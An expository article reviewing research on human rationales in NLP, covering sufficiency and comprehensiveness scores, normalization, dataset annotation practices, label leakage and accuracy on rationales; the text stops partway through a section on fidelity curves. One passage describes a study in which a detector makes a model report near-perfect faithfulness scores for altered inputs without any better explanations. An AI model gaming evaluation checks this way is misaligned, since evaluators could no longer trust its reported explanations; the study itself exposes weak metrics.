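# Chenhao Tan and Samuel Carton on evaluating human rationales and learning from them

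## Human rationales and the two measures used to judge them

A rationale is the part of a text that justifies its label, such as the insulting words in a comment labelled as a personal attack. A human rationale is one marked by a person. In two papers, Samuel Carton and Chenhao Tan tested how useful human rationales are to a language model. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, asked whether a human rationale holds enough information for a model to make its prediction, and found that it often does not. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022), in *What to Learn, and How*, asked when training on human rationales makes a model more accurate.

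### A rationale with a hole in it

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which each example pairs a Wikipedia passage with a claim, and the task is to decide whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. In one example, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The passage describes *No Way Out* as Puff Daddy's debut studio album and gives the date in a sentence that begins "It was released on July 1, 1997".

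A FEVER rationale consists of one unbroken stretch of the passage plus the claim itself. Carton and colleagues point out that the human rationale for this item lacks the album's title. Since the claim names the album, the title is presumably missing from the marked stretch, which gives a release date for "It" without identifying what "It" refers to. A human reader fills that in without noticing, but the model didn't. It was almost certain of one answer when given the full passage and of the opposite answer when given only the rationale. The rationale scored 0.005 on sufficiency, a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

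The way FEVER stores evidence can easily produce such gaps. Each piece of evidence is a sentence stored under the title of its Wikipedia page, and the sentence may be unclear without that title. For example, *fever gold evidence*, a copy of the data on Hugging Face, includes a sentence as part of the evidence against the claim that *Life After Death* is by Eminem. The sentence describes "a double album" released after "his death" but names neither the album nor the man.

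In the computations, a rationale is a mask, a list with a one for every word in the rationale and a zero for every other word. In 2020, Carton and colleagues applied the mask by deleting the words with a zero. They kept the model's special markers for the start of the text and the boundary between the passage and the claim. Swapping the ones and zeros before applying the mask leaves the text without its rationale.

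### Agreement with people and effect on the model

Models can also produce rationales, by selecting words or giving each word a score. Researchers can judge these rationales by comparing them with the words a person marked. They can also judge them without human annotations, by deleting words from the text and seeing how this affects the model's prediction.

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built both tests into a benchmark, a shared set of data and scores for comparing methods, using seven datasets with human rationales. For models that select words outright, they divided the number of words shared by the machine's span and the human's span by the number of words that either span covers, and counted anything above one half as a match. They also scored overlap word by word. For models that score every word, they measured how well the ranking placed human-marked words at the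 top. The deletion tests were sufficiency, which measures how well the prediction is preserved when only the rationale is left, and comprehensiveness, which measures how far confidence falls when the rationale is removed.

DeYoung and colleagues distinguished plausible rationales from faithful ones. A rationale is plausible if people find it agreeable, and overlap with human markings is evidence of that. It is faithful if it contains the words the model relied on. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, they compared two ways of scoring words: attention weights, which a network uses to weigh its inputs as it combines them, and LIME, which alters the text many times to work out which words move the prediction. Attention agreed slightly better with the human markings, 0.244 against 0.208. But deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.213 on average, while deleting attention's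 top words lowered it by 0.036, barely more than the 0.029 lost by deleting words at random. Judging by overlap alone would therefore have favored the less faithful explanation.

As far as Carton and colleagues knew, nobody before 2020 had systematically run the deletion tests on human rationales. The most likely reason is that human rationales were already the standard for judging other rationales. Researchers turned to deletion tests mostly when they had no human rationales to compare with. DeYoung and colleagues assumed that rationales should be sufficient "by definition". They worried that annotators might stop before marking all the evidence, and they collected fuller markings for some test sets. The markings also looked reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement between annotators was 0.73 for MultiRC and 0.85 for FEVER, although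 the FEVER figure is based on only 24 documents.

Agreement of that kind is weaker support than it seems, because it shows only that people mark the same words, and they might all leave out the same album title.

It is somewhat odd to ask whether a human rationale is faithful to a model, since the person who marked it was not trying to describe one. Here the deletion tests measure whether the model's prediction depends on the words a person considers decisive. If it doesn't, the two kinds of score in a benchmark like ERASER can conflict. A machine rationale could match the human one exactly, get full marks for overlap, and still do badly on sufficiency.

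### The two formulas

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness started out as conditions for a good rationale. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) required that the rationale predict the label as well as the full text does (sufficiency), that the remaining text predict it clearly worse (comprehensiveness), and that the rationale be short and mostly in one piece (compactness).

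Their example shows why sufficiency alone is not enough. In a two-part model, an extractor picks words from a text and a predictor assigns a label from those words. If the extractor always picks the first word when the label is negative and the last word when it is positive, the predictor can learn to infer the label from the word's position. The one-word rationale is then perfectly sufficient but explains nothing. The comprehensiveness condition rules it out because all the real evidence remains in the rest of the text.

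DeYoung and colleagues turned the two conditions into scores for a given model and text, and Carton and colleagues adjusted the scores. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicts from the full text. Then:

Suff = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale only))

Comp = max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale removed))

Higher scores are better on both measures, which Carton and colleagues together call *fidelity*. Both are always calculated for the class the model predicted, even if that prediction was wrong, so a rationale can score well by preserving the model's mistake.

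Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.70 when the model sees only the rationale, and 0.35 when it sees the review without the rationale. Sufficiency is then 1 − (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.80, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. The model would still predict "positive" from the rationale alone, but it would switch to "negative" if the rationale were removed.

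If the rationale alone had raised the probability to 0.95, perhaps because it left out a complaint about the ending, the difference would be −0.05. The max(0, …) in the formula would replace this with zero, so sufficiency would be 1.

ERASER does not clip its scores, and it calculates sufficiency as p(full text) − p(rationale only). The invented review would get 0.20 in the first case and −0.05 in the second, with lower scores being better. This can mislead readers comparing papers, because a sufficiency of 0.1 is excellent in ERASER and very poor in Carton and colleagues' version. Higher comprehensiveness is better in both versions, but ERASER lets the score go below zero when a model becomes more confident without the rationale. Carton and colleagues clipped the scores to keep them between 0 and 1 and to simplify later calculations. They also checked the unclipped versions and found little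 difference in practice.

The *No Way Out* scores let us estimate the probability the model gave its original answer under each condition. A sufficiency of 0.005 means that this probability fell by 0.995 when the model saw only the rationale, so it must have been at least 0.995 with the full text and at most 0.005 with the rationale alone. A comprehensiveness of 0.224 means that it was still about 0.77 after the rationale was removed. This is surprising because the claim counts as part of a FEVER rationale, so removing the rationale should have left the model with no claim to judge. A built-in bias towards one answer would explain the result, and such a bias can distort either score.

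The two fidelity scores also don't penalize length. A rationale that marked every word of a text would have perfect sufficiency, and removing it would leave nothing. Yu and colleagues' compactness condition was meant to prevent this.

Each p in these formulas comes from a particular model, so the same rationale can score differently with another model. Carton and colleagues used four kinds of model in 2020: logistic regression and random forests, which are older statistical methods; the LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word; and RoBERTa. They did most of their analysis with RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four, and used BERT for the 2022 paper. BERT and RoBERTa are language models that learn general patterns from large amounts of text and that researchers then train further for a task such as classification. The version of RoBERTa used here has roughly 117 million parameters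 (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by 2026 standards, and BERT is of similar size.

### The six datasets

The 2020 paper covers six datasets, four of them from ERASER. In WikiAttack, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and Movie, the label is a judgement about a single text. In MultiRC, FEVER and E-SNLI, it depends on how two texts relate, such as a passage and a claim. The figures are averages from Carton and colleagues.

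| Dataset | Task | Text length (words) | Share of words marked | All evidence meant to be marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Does a Wikipedia comment contain a personal attack? | 51.8 | 19.1% | Yes |
| SST | Is a snippet of a film review positive or negative? | 19.3 | 34.6% | Yes |
| Movie | Is a full film review positive or negative? | 774.3 | 11.3% | No |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage true? | 321.7 | 22.9% | Yes |
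| FEVER | Does a passage support or refute a claim? | 320.7 | 24.0% | No |
| E-SNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it, or neither? | 21.3 | 25.2% | Yes |

The last column matters for comprehensiveness. If annotators could stop after finding one good piece of evidence, the remaining text may well contain more, so a low score is to be expected. The entries are judgements, however, and researchers disagree about some of them. DeYoung and colleagues count FEVER's rationales as more or less complete, but Carton and colleagues do not expect them to be. Carton and colleagues are also inconsistent about MultiRC, listing its rationales as complete when they describe the data and as incomplete when they discuss the results.

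"Human rationale" also covers different activities. In MultiRC it means the two to four sentences that someone needs to answer the question. One passage, for example, is about a girl called Susan inviting friends to her birthday party, and the question is how many people she called. Carton and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that the query is always part of the rationale in both MultiRC and FEVER. The Movie annotators marked phrases that supported the verdict but were not told to find them all.

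Annotators for SST rated the sentiment of every phrase in a snippet, from single words up to the whole, but did not mark rationales. Carton and colleagues derived rationales from the ratings with an algorithm that starts from the whole snippet and works down, keeping a phrase if its rating is more extreme than that of any smaller phrase inside it. This picks out expressions like "top notch". The results are a reasonable stand-in for human rationales, though an algorithm chose the words.

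WikiAttack has 115,859 comments, but only 1,049 have human rationales. Annotators were asked to highlight personal attacks, so the rationale for a harmless comment is usually empty. On average, they highlighted about 35% of the words in attacking comments and under 5% in the others.

E-SNLI has a similar imbalance, for a different reason. DeYoung and colleagues describe how its annotators followed different highlighting rules for each label. If the first sentence implied the second, they had to highlight at least one word in the first. For a contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence. For a neutral pair, where neither held, they could highlight words only in the second. Rationales cover close to 40% of the words when the first sentence implies the second and about 16% when the pair is neutral. Someone who knew these rules could often guess the label just from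 where the highlighting fell, and a model trained on the highlighted text might learn to do the same.

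## How human rationales score, and whether the fault lies in the rationale or the measure

Carton and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the full texts and scored the human rationales with each one. RoBERTa was the most accurate model on every dataset. The LSTM was generally second, although it did poorly on the long reviews in Movie, and the random forest and logistic regression were less accurate.

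The scores were mixed, and Carton and colleagues concluded that human rationales "do not necessarily have high sufficiency and comprehensiveness". With RoBERTa, average sufficiency was 0.77 on E-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC, which means that the model lost an average of 0.23 and 0.15 of its confidence when it had only the words people marked. Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so the model usually kept a good part of its confidence when the human rationale was removed. The experiment did not include machine rationales, so these scores are low only in comparison with a perfect 1.

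In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the better model, than for logistic regression or the random forest. Comprehensiveness scores, however, were higher for RoBERTa and very low for the older methods. If two sets of rationales are scored with different models, a difference in their scores might therefore reflect the models rather than the rationales.

The comprehensiveness scores didn't match what the annotators' instructions would suggest either. The Movie annotators were free to stop early, yet Movie had the second-highest comprehensiveness of the six datasets, after E-SNLI. MultiRC came fourth, which Carton and colleagues also call unexpected, since at this point in the paper they count its rationales as incomplete.

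Sufficiency was fairly even across labels within each dataset except E-SNLI, but comprehensiveness varied. In FEVER, removing the marked evidence hurt the prediction more for "refutes" than for "supports". Movie and MultiRC had similar gaps, even though rationales in all three datasets are about equally long for each label.

The strangest result was on WikiAttack, where sufficiency was higher for harmless comments than for attacks, even though annotators highlighted little or nothing in the harmless ones. For one comment, roughly "makes sense, have a good one", the human rationale scored 0.971 on sufficiency and 0 on comprehensiveness.

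### Allowing for the model's default answer

The explanation is that the WikiAttack model predicts "no attack" even when it gets no text at all. An empty rationale therefore preserves a "no attack" prediction almost perfectly. To correct for such defaults, Carton and colleagues measured how much of the model's confidence came from the text in the first place. Their *null difference* is the drop in confidence between the full text and an empty input, and they used it to rescale both scores:

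NullDiff = max(0, p(full text) − p(empty text))

NormSuff = (Suff(rationale) − Suff(empty rationale)) / (1 − Suff(empty rationale))

NormComp = Comp(rationale) / NullDiff

As before, each p is the probability of the class the model predicted from the full text. The denominator of NormSuff is also equal to the null difference, and Carton and colleagues clipped both results to keep them between 0 and 1. When the probability for the rationale lies between the other two, the formula for normalized sufficiency simplifies to:

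NormSuff = (p(rationale only) − p(empty text)) / (p(full text) − p(empty text))

This is the share of the confidence gained from the text that the rationale supplies by itself. Two invented models show the difference it makes:

| | p(full text) | p(rationale only) | p(empty text) | Sufficiency | Null difference | Normalized sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a strong default | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
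| Model with a weak default | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Raw sufficiency is the same for both models. But the first was already at 0.75 with no text, and the rationale added only 0.05 of the 0.15 that the full text added. For the second, the rationale added 0.50 of the 0.60 that the full text added.

Normalization has the opposite effect on comprehensiveness. If removing the rationale lowered each model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.80, raw comprehensiveness would be 0.10 for both, but normalized comprehensiveness would be 0.67 for the model with the strong default and 0.17 for the other.

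On the real data, normalized sufficiency for harmless WikiAttack comments fell sharply, meaning their rationales were barely more informative than empty ones. The gap in comprehensiveness between FEVER's two labels closed, so Carton and colleagues attribute it to the model's bias. In Movie and MultiRC, rationales for negative reviews and false answers were still more comprehensive than those for positive reviews and true answers. A default answer can't explain these gaps, and Carton and colleagues suggest that they come from how the model learned these particular tasks.

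Normalization also removed most of the apparent advantage of the weaker models. Suppose a two-class model gives its answer a probability of 0.60 with the full text and 0.50 with no text. Removing all the text lowers the probability by only 0.10, so even an empty rationale gets a raw sufficiency of 0.90. A more confident model's probability can drop further, so its raw sufficiency can be lower.

The exception was logistic regression on SST, where both normalized scores were very high. Carton and colleagues attributed this to the model's low confidence, since its probabilities were often between 0.5 and 0.7. When the null difference is only 0.10, a drop of 0.08 after removing the rationale gives a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.80. Normalized scores are therefore least trustworthy when the text hardly changes the model's output, and they are undefined when the null difference is zero.

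Factors other than a model's default answer also limit its scores. In *Normalized AOPC* (2024), Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues studied versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that average the drop in confidence as words are removed one by one. For very short Yelp reviews, they tried every order of removal to find the highest score any explanation could get. This ceiling was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling scores to these limits often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within a single model.

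Testing a model on an empty input can't reveal such ceilings. In a toy example from Edin and colleagues, two models each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The first uses weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second uses 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both produce 1 when all the inputs are present and 0 when none are, so their null differences are identical. Yet a perfectly accurate ranking of the inputs gets an average comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second depends heavily on one input. A human rationale could score lower for the same reason if the model relies a little on each of many words.

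The scores also depend on when training stops. Carton and colleagues found that RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness could keep changing, as sufficiency did on FEVER. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness and accuracy peaked at different times. Most of these changes were modest but could decide a close comparison between two methods. The fidelity of the human rationales on MultiRC also rose as Carton and colleagues adjusted the settings of logistic regression, even though that model never did well on the task.

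Newer models vary just as much. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, scored human rationales with BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo on six datasets, including SST and E-SNLI. When the rest of the text was removed, BERT generally became less confident, while ModernBERT became more confident on average. Kamp and colleagues suggest renaming the measure "contextual impact", because it reflects how the unmarked words affect the prediction. A low score could mean that those words contain real evidence or that the model picked up a shortcut from them.

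Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) still used normalized scores in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case*, applying them to machine rationales for predictions about whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. The rationales scored well on fidelity but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts gave, though the expert comparison covered only ten cases. This is the reverse of the 2020 result, in which human rationales could score badly on fidelity.

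### What annotators leave out

Some low scores come from annotator mistakes. One WikiAttack comment contains two attacks, but the annotator highlighted only one. The highlighted words had a perfect sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of only 0.001, because the other attack kept the model just as confident without those words. Annotators were supposed to mark every attack, so the low comprehensiveness correctly reflects a flaw in the rationale.

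Kamp and colleagues' results suggest that such omissions matter more widely. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, several annotators marked words in each post. Kamp and colleagues built one set of rationales from the words any annotator had marked and another from the words all of them had marked. The more inclusive rationales were more sufficient for all four models. This shows that a strict annotator can lower the score, but it doesn't prove that the extra words were good evidence, because longer rationales have an advantage on sufficiency anyway.

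Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues more generally against treating human rationales as a gold standard. A rationale contains evidence, and Tan holds that evidence does not explain anything without an account of how it leads to the label. In the *No Way Out* example, the evidence is the sentence that names the album and the sentence that gives the release date. An explanation would add that "It" refers to the album and that the date belongs to "released". Marking both sentences would repair the FEVER rationale that lacked the title, but a reader would still have to make those connections.

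Tan also points out that annotators answer different questions. "Why does this text have this label?" is too open-ended to ask directly, so researchers substitute something more specific:

- For Movie, annotators highlighted the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it.
- For another set of reviews, the instruction was to highlight *all* words that reflect the sentiment.
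- For WikiAttack, annotators highlighted whatever they considered a personal attack.
- For FEVER, they considered whether the selected sentences alone would give them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim.

The FEVER question is close to a sufficiency test with a person in place of the model. The Movie annotators were not asked for complete evidence, so low comprehensiveness there would not be their fault.

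Finally, Tan argues that being able to predict something does not mean being able to explain it. Most people know that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say why. Tan also cites psychological research showing that people's reports of their own thinking can be very inaccurate, and notes that everyday explanations always leave steps out.

These are good reasons for caution, but Tan did not measure how often annotators go wrong. The argument about self-knowledge also seems weaker for highlighting than for written explanations. Someone who marks an insult is pointing at the text and doesn't need to know how they recognized it. The worry is more serious for a long film review, where the verdict may rest on many small impressions.

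### What the measures get wrong

Carton and colleagues suggest that a human rationale may also score badly because the model misuses the relevant words it contains. In one E-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying" down on it in the second. The annotator marked those two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. Sufficiency was only 0.002, and normalization can't help because the model gave its original answer almost no probability when it had only the rationale.

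Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to learn the expected rule. But comprehensiveness was 0.999, so the model's confidence depended almost entirely on the same two words, which suggests it could use them well enough inside whole sentences. The low score may instead have arisen because the model had never trained on pairs of bare words. Either way, the score is poor evidence that the annotator left something out.

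Sufficiency may be the wrong criterion for some tasks. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) examines explanations that people write in their own words. One question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the possible answers are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. This explanation complements the question, so a model given only the explanation and the answer choices has a different task to solve.

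To test how much this matters, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model on the explanations alone and another on the explanations together with the original input. Adding the input raised accuracy from 84.84% to 90.42% on one version of CoS-E, the dataset the hamburger question comes from, and from 68.63% to 80.84% on another. On E-SNLI, accuracy rose only from 97.67% to 98.72%, probably because its annotators had to write explanations that made sense on their own. Each model was tested on the same kind of input it was trained on, so unfamiliar text can't explain the gap.

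The experiment does not cover marked words, and its results don't apply directly to Carton and colleagues' datasets. In MultiRC and FEVER the question or claim is part of the rationale, which avoids the hamburger problem. But Wiegreffe and colleagues also argue that marked words are bound to fall short on reasoning tasks, because a step in the reasoning is missing from the text. Their E-SNLI example depends on knowing that a child need not be a daughter and a woman need not be her mother. An annotator can highlight "child" and "daughter", but the text has no words that state that step.

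A model can also get excellent scores without any improvement in its explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this by adding a detector to an ordinary model. The detector identifies whether an input is a full text, an explanation by itself, or a text with its explanation removed. Full texts go to the original model. The system reports complete confidence in the original answer when it gets an explanation by itself, and zero confidence in that answer when it gets a text without its explanation.

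On Movie, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations or the model's predictions on full texts. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 on the unaltered model. Normalization would not prevent such inflation, because the null difference also comes from the model's response to an altered text.

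The experiment by Hsia and colleagues shows that the scores depend on how a model treats texts with pieces missing, which can change completely while the model's behavior on normal texts stays the same. A score, high or low, therefore doesn't directly measure the words a person marked. The experiment doesn't show that the 2020 scores were wrong, because Hsia and colleagues tested machine explanations, and nobody had tampered with the models that Carton and colleagues used.

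Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved this with an invented model that has four inputs. After rescaling to probabilities, the model's confidence is 1 with all the inputs and 0 with none. One rationale consists of inputs 2 and 3, and another of inputs 3 and 4. In the form of the measures where higher is better, the results are:

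| Rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Inputs 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Inputs 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency, and inputs 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness. The null difference is 1, so normalization does not change any of the four scores. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often with real texts or human rationales.

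Shanklin and colleagues argue that the conflict comes from an ambiguity in rationales. Highlighting some words could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. For human rationales, the annotators' instructions can help show which is meant. FEVER's annotators had to choose sentences that would be convincing by themselves, so it is fair to count the missing album title against them. WikiAttack's annotators had to find every attack, so comprehensiveness is the better test of their work. Movie's annotators had to pick out the most important phrases, which neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness quite tests.

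## What human rationales contribute to correct predictions

Sufficiency measures whether a model keeps its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to a proposed answer being false, but the answer is true. Given only the rationale, the model lowers that probability to 0.30. Its prediction is now correct, but sufficiency is 1 − (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.50, which is a poor score.

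Corrections of this kind were common enough on MultiRC to raise overall accuracy. Carton and colleagues found in 2020 that RoBERTa was more accurate with the human rationales alone than with the full passages, even though their average sufficiency was only 0.85. On SST, where average sufficiency was almost the same, using the rationales alone lowered accuracy.

The 2022 paper by Carton and colleagues gives an example from MultiRC. The passage, about Susan's birthday party, says that she called all of her friends and that she has five, then gives their replies one at a time. The question is how many people she called, and the proposed answer is five. A model trained without human rationales spread its attention over the passage and got this wrong. The same model got it right when it was given only the human rationale, which leaves out the distracting replies.

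Low sufficiency doesn't indicate a wrong prediction in newer models either. Kamp and colleagues found that models were generally more accurate on the texts with the least sufficient rationales than on those with the most sufficient ones. This is partly arithmetic, because the probability of the correct label can only fall far if it starts high.

### Three ways to train and test

To measure accuracy directly, Carton and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa in three ways:

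| Training text | Test text | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Ordinary accuracy |
| Full | Rationale only | Accuracy on rationales when shortened text is new to the model |
| Rationale only | Rationale only | Accuracy on rationales when shortened text is familiar |

On four of the six datasets, at least one of the rationale-only tests gave higher accuracy than full text. Tan and Carton had expected full text to do best on every dataset, because it is complete and is what the model was trained on. Training on rationales instead improved accuracy on rationales in four datasets, and raised it above the full-text accuracy in three of those.

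The human rationales for Movie, MultiRC and FEVER did well when judged by accuracy, while those for WikiAttack and SST did poorly. Carton and colleagues called the E-SNLI result mixed because accuracy dropped sharply when the model had trained on full text but recovered when it had trained on rationales. The WikiAttack result is based on little data because few of its comments have rationales. Normalized scores also rank the datasets differently, with MultiRC's rationales less sufficient than SST's.

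Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, provide an independent check. They trained and tested one BERT model on full texts and another on human rationales, to find out how well a system that selects its own rationales could possibly do. The scores are F1, which combines a model's false alarms and misses into one number and is broadly comparable to accuracy here:

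| Dataset | Full text | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 76.6 |
| Movie | 91.0 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 65.6 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference (results of medical trials) | 52.1 | 71.7 |

The direction agrees with the 2020 finding for all three datasets that the studies share, but the two largest gains are less impressive than they look. The documents in BoolQ and Evidence Inference were too long for BERT, so the "full text" model received only one excerpt from each, chosen for its word overlap with the question. On Evidence Inference, only 51.8% of these excerpts contained a human rationale, so the full-text model often lacked the evidence.

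Movie may have a milder version of the same problem. The average review has 774 words, but BERT and RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. A short rationale can include a phrase from the final paragraph that is cut off when the model is given the full review.

Tasks with long documents have more to gain from human rationales, even when the whole document fits in the model's input. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021) points out that in fact checking and question answering, human rationales mark the text that contains the required information, which must be found to reach the answer. In contrast, SST's snippets average 19 words, so there is little to search through.

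*Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) reports a similar benefit. When models were given the paragraph a person had marked, their average F1 for hypotheses was 0.73, compared with 0.50 for the best automatic search. For statistical evidence, the marked paragraph raised the average from 0.29 to only 0.52, because the models still made mistakes with variables and numbers.

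### Unfamiliar text and leaked labels

In 2022, Carton and colleagues called a model's accuracy on human rationales *human sufficiency-accuracy*. They measured it first with an unadapted BERT, meaning one that had trained only on full texts:

| Dataset | Accuracy on full text | Accuracy on human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% |

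They then tested an adapted model, which had also trained on rationales. On E-SNLI, its accuracy on rationales rose to nearly 100%, well above BERT's accuracy with the full text.

Carton and colleagues argue that the unadapted model understates the value of rationales because it was not trained on such fragmentary text. An adapted model has been trained on fragments, but it may overstate the value of rationales by exploiting *label leakage*, in which the way a rationale was marked reveals the label. They infer that the true benefit lies between the two estimates.

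Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain that a model's response to a kind of input it never trained on depends heavily on chance factors such as its random initial weights. A low score on text with words removed may therefore have little to do with the missing words.

The method of removing words also affects accuracy. When Hase and colleagues removed random words from movie-review snippets, deleting them lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 percentage points more than leaving them in place and blocking the model's attention to them. Carton and colleagues deleted words in their 2020 study, so their method could account for some of the drop on SST.

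*Label leakage* has a formal definition in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024). A method of choosing words is free of it if:

p(label | the chosen words, and the fact that this method chose them) = p(label | the chosen words)

E-SNLI fails this test because its highlighting rules depended on the label. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave annotators the correct label along with the two sentences, and only neutral pairs could have nothing highlighted in the first sentence. If the first sentence has no highlights, the label must therefore be neutral, and if the second has none, it must be entailment. A model trained on rationales can learn these patterns without comparing the sentences.

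E-SNLI's sentence pairs contain another shortcut. Camburu and colleagues cite a finding that a model can reach 67% accuracy from the second sentence alone, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. The unadapted BERT's 73.9% on rationales is only about seven points higher, although the two figures come from different models.

### Does the true benefit lie between the estimates?

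The inference is a reasonable rule of thumb, but neither estimate is a firm limit. The unadapted model's score can be too high because a rationale can leak the label even to a model that hasn't been trained on rationales. In 2020, RoBERTa defaulted strongly to "neutral" on E-SNLI, and neutral pairs have the shortest rationales. If BERT has the same default, it will tend to answer "neutral" when it sees only a few words, and will often be right even when those words don't support the answer.

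A rationale can also leak the label through what it leaves out. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a hospital note saying that a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but omitting "denies" might raise the apparent chance to 80%. They proved that, even for an ideal model, an explanation made with knowledge of the true label can predict that label better than the full text does, while one made without that knowledge cannot do so on average.

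Jethani and colleagues wrote about automatic methods, but their reasoning also applies to people. The Movie annotators marked phrases that supported a review's verdict, so they had reason to leave out praise in a negative review and complaints in a positive one. Such omissions make the verdict easier to predict for both adapted and unadapted models, so both estimates could be higher than the true benefit.

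The adapted model's score can also be too low. In two of the six datasets studied in 2020, training on rationales did not improve accuracy on rationales. A model trained only on short extracts has much less text to learn from and may learn the task less well.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the dataset:

- **MultiRC:** The unadapted BERT gained 5.8 points from rationales, and Paranjape and colleagues' model, which trained on them, gained 9.8. Leakage is also less likely here. The marked sentences are the ones needed to answer the question, so a true answer and a false answer to the same question should have the same sentences marked. The benefit is probably real.
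- **FEVER:** The corresponding changes were a loss of 0.8 points and a gain of 2.3. Any benefit is small.
- **E-SNLI:** The estimates run from 73.9% to nearly 100%, with the full-text accuracy of 89.7% in between. They don't show whether rationales help or hurt.

Training on randomly shortened texts would give a better estimate. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. A model trained this way learns to handle gaps but can't learn that certain gaps go with certain labels. The training lowered accuracy on full texts by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and raised it by up to 22.9 points on shortened ones. Jethani and colleagues use random removal for the same reason when training a separate model that only evaluates explanations.

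Neither paper applied the method to human rationales. Using it on E-SNLI could show how much of the jump to nearly 100% came from the highlighting patterns. It would not correct for leakage through omission, because a note without "denies" misleads even a model trained on text with missing words.

### Gains and losses on MultiRC

An average gain of 5.8 points hides changes in both directions. Carton and colleagues report that about 74% of MultiRC's human rationales allow the model to answer correctly and 26% do not. In the 26% group, the model's accuracy with the full text is 27%. Together with the overall full-text accuracy of 68.1%, these figures are enough to work out what happens to 100 typical examples:

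| | Right with full text | Wrong with full text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with rationale | 61 | 13 | 74 |
| Wrong with rationale | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The 7 is 27% of 26, and the other numbers follow by subtraction. Replacing the full text with the rationale therefore corrects about 13 answers and makes about 7 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of about 6. Carton and colleagues do not report these derived figures in this form.

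Carton and colleagues also report that the model's accuracy on rationales in the 26% group is 0%. This is true by definition, since the group consists of the examples that the model gets wrong from the rationale, so it is not separate evidence that the rationales are bad.

The 27% is more informative. The task has only two labels, so guessing would get about half of these examples right, but the model does much worse than that even with the whole passage. Many of them are probably too hard for BERT even with a more complete rationale. The 7 spoiled answers are more likely to come from incomplete rationales, because the model answered correctly when it had the rest of the text.

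Almost any change to a model's input will correct some predictions and make others wrong, so some of the 13 corrections and 7 losses may be noise. The net gain is more reliable than either count.

### How the words in a rationale work together

Accuracy doesn't show whether a rationale needs all of its words. In 2020, Carton and colleagues drew *fidelity curves* to find out. They randomly dropped 5% of the words from each rationale, then 10%, and so on until none were left, and calculated normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness at each step. They repeated the random removals several times and averaged the results.

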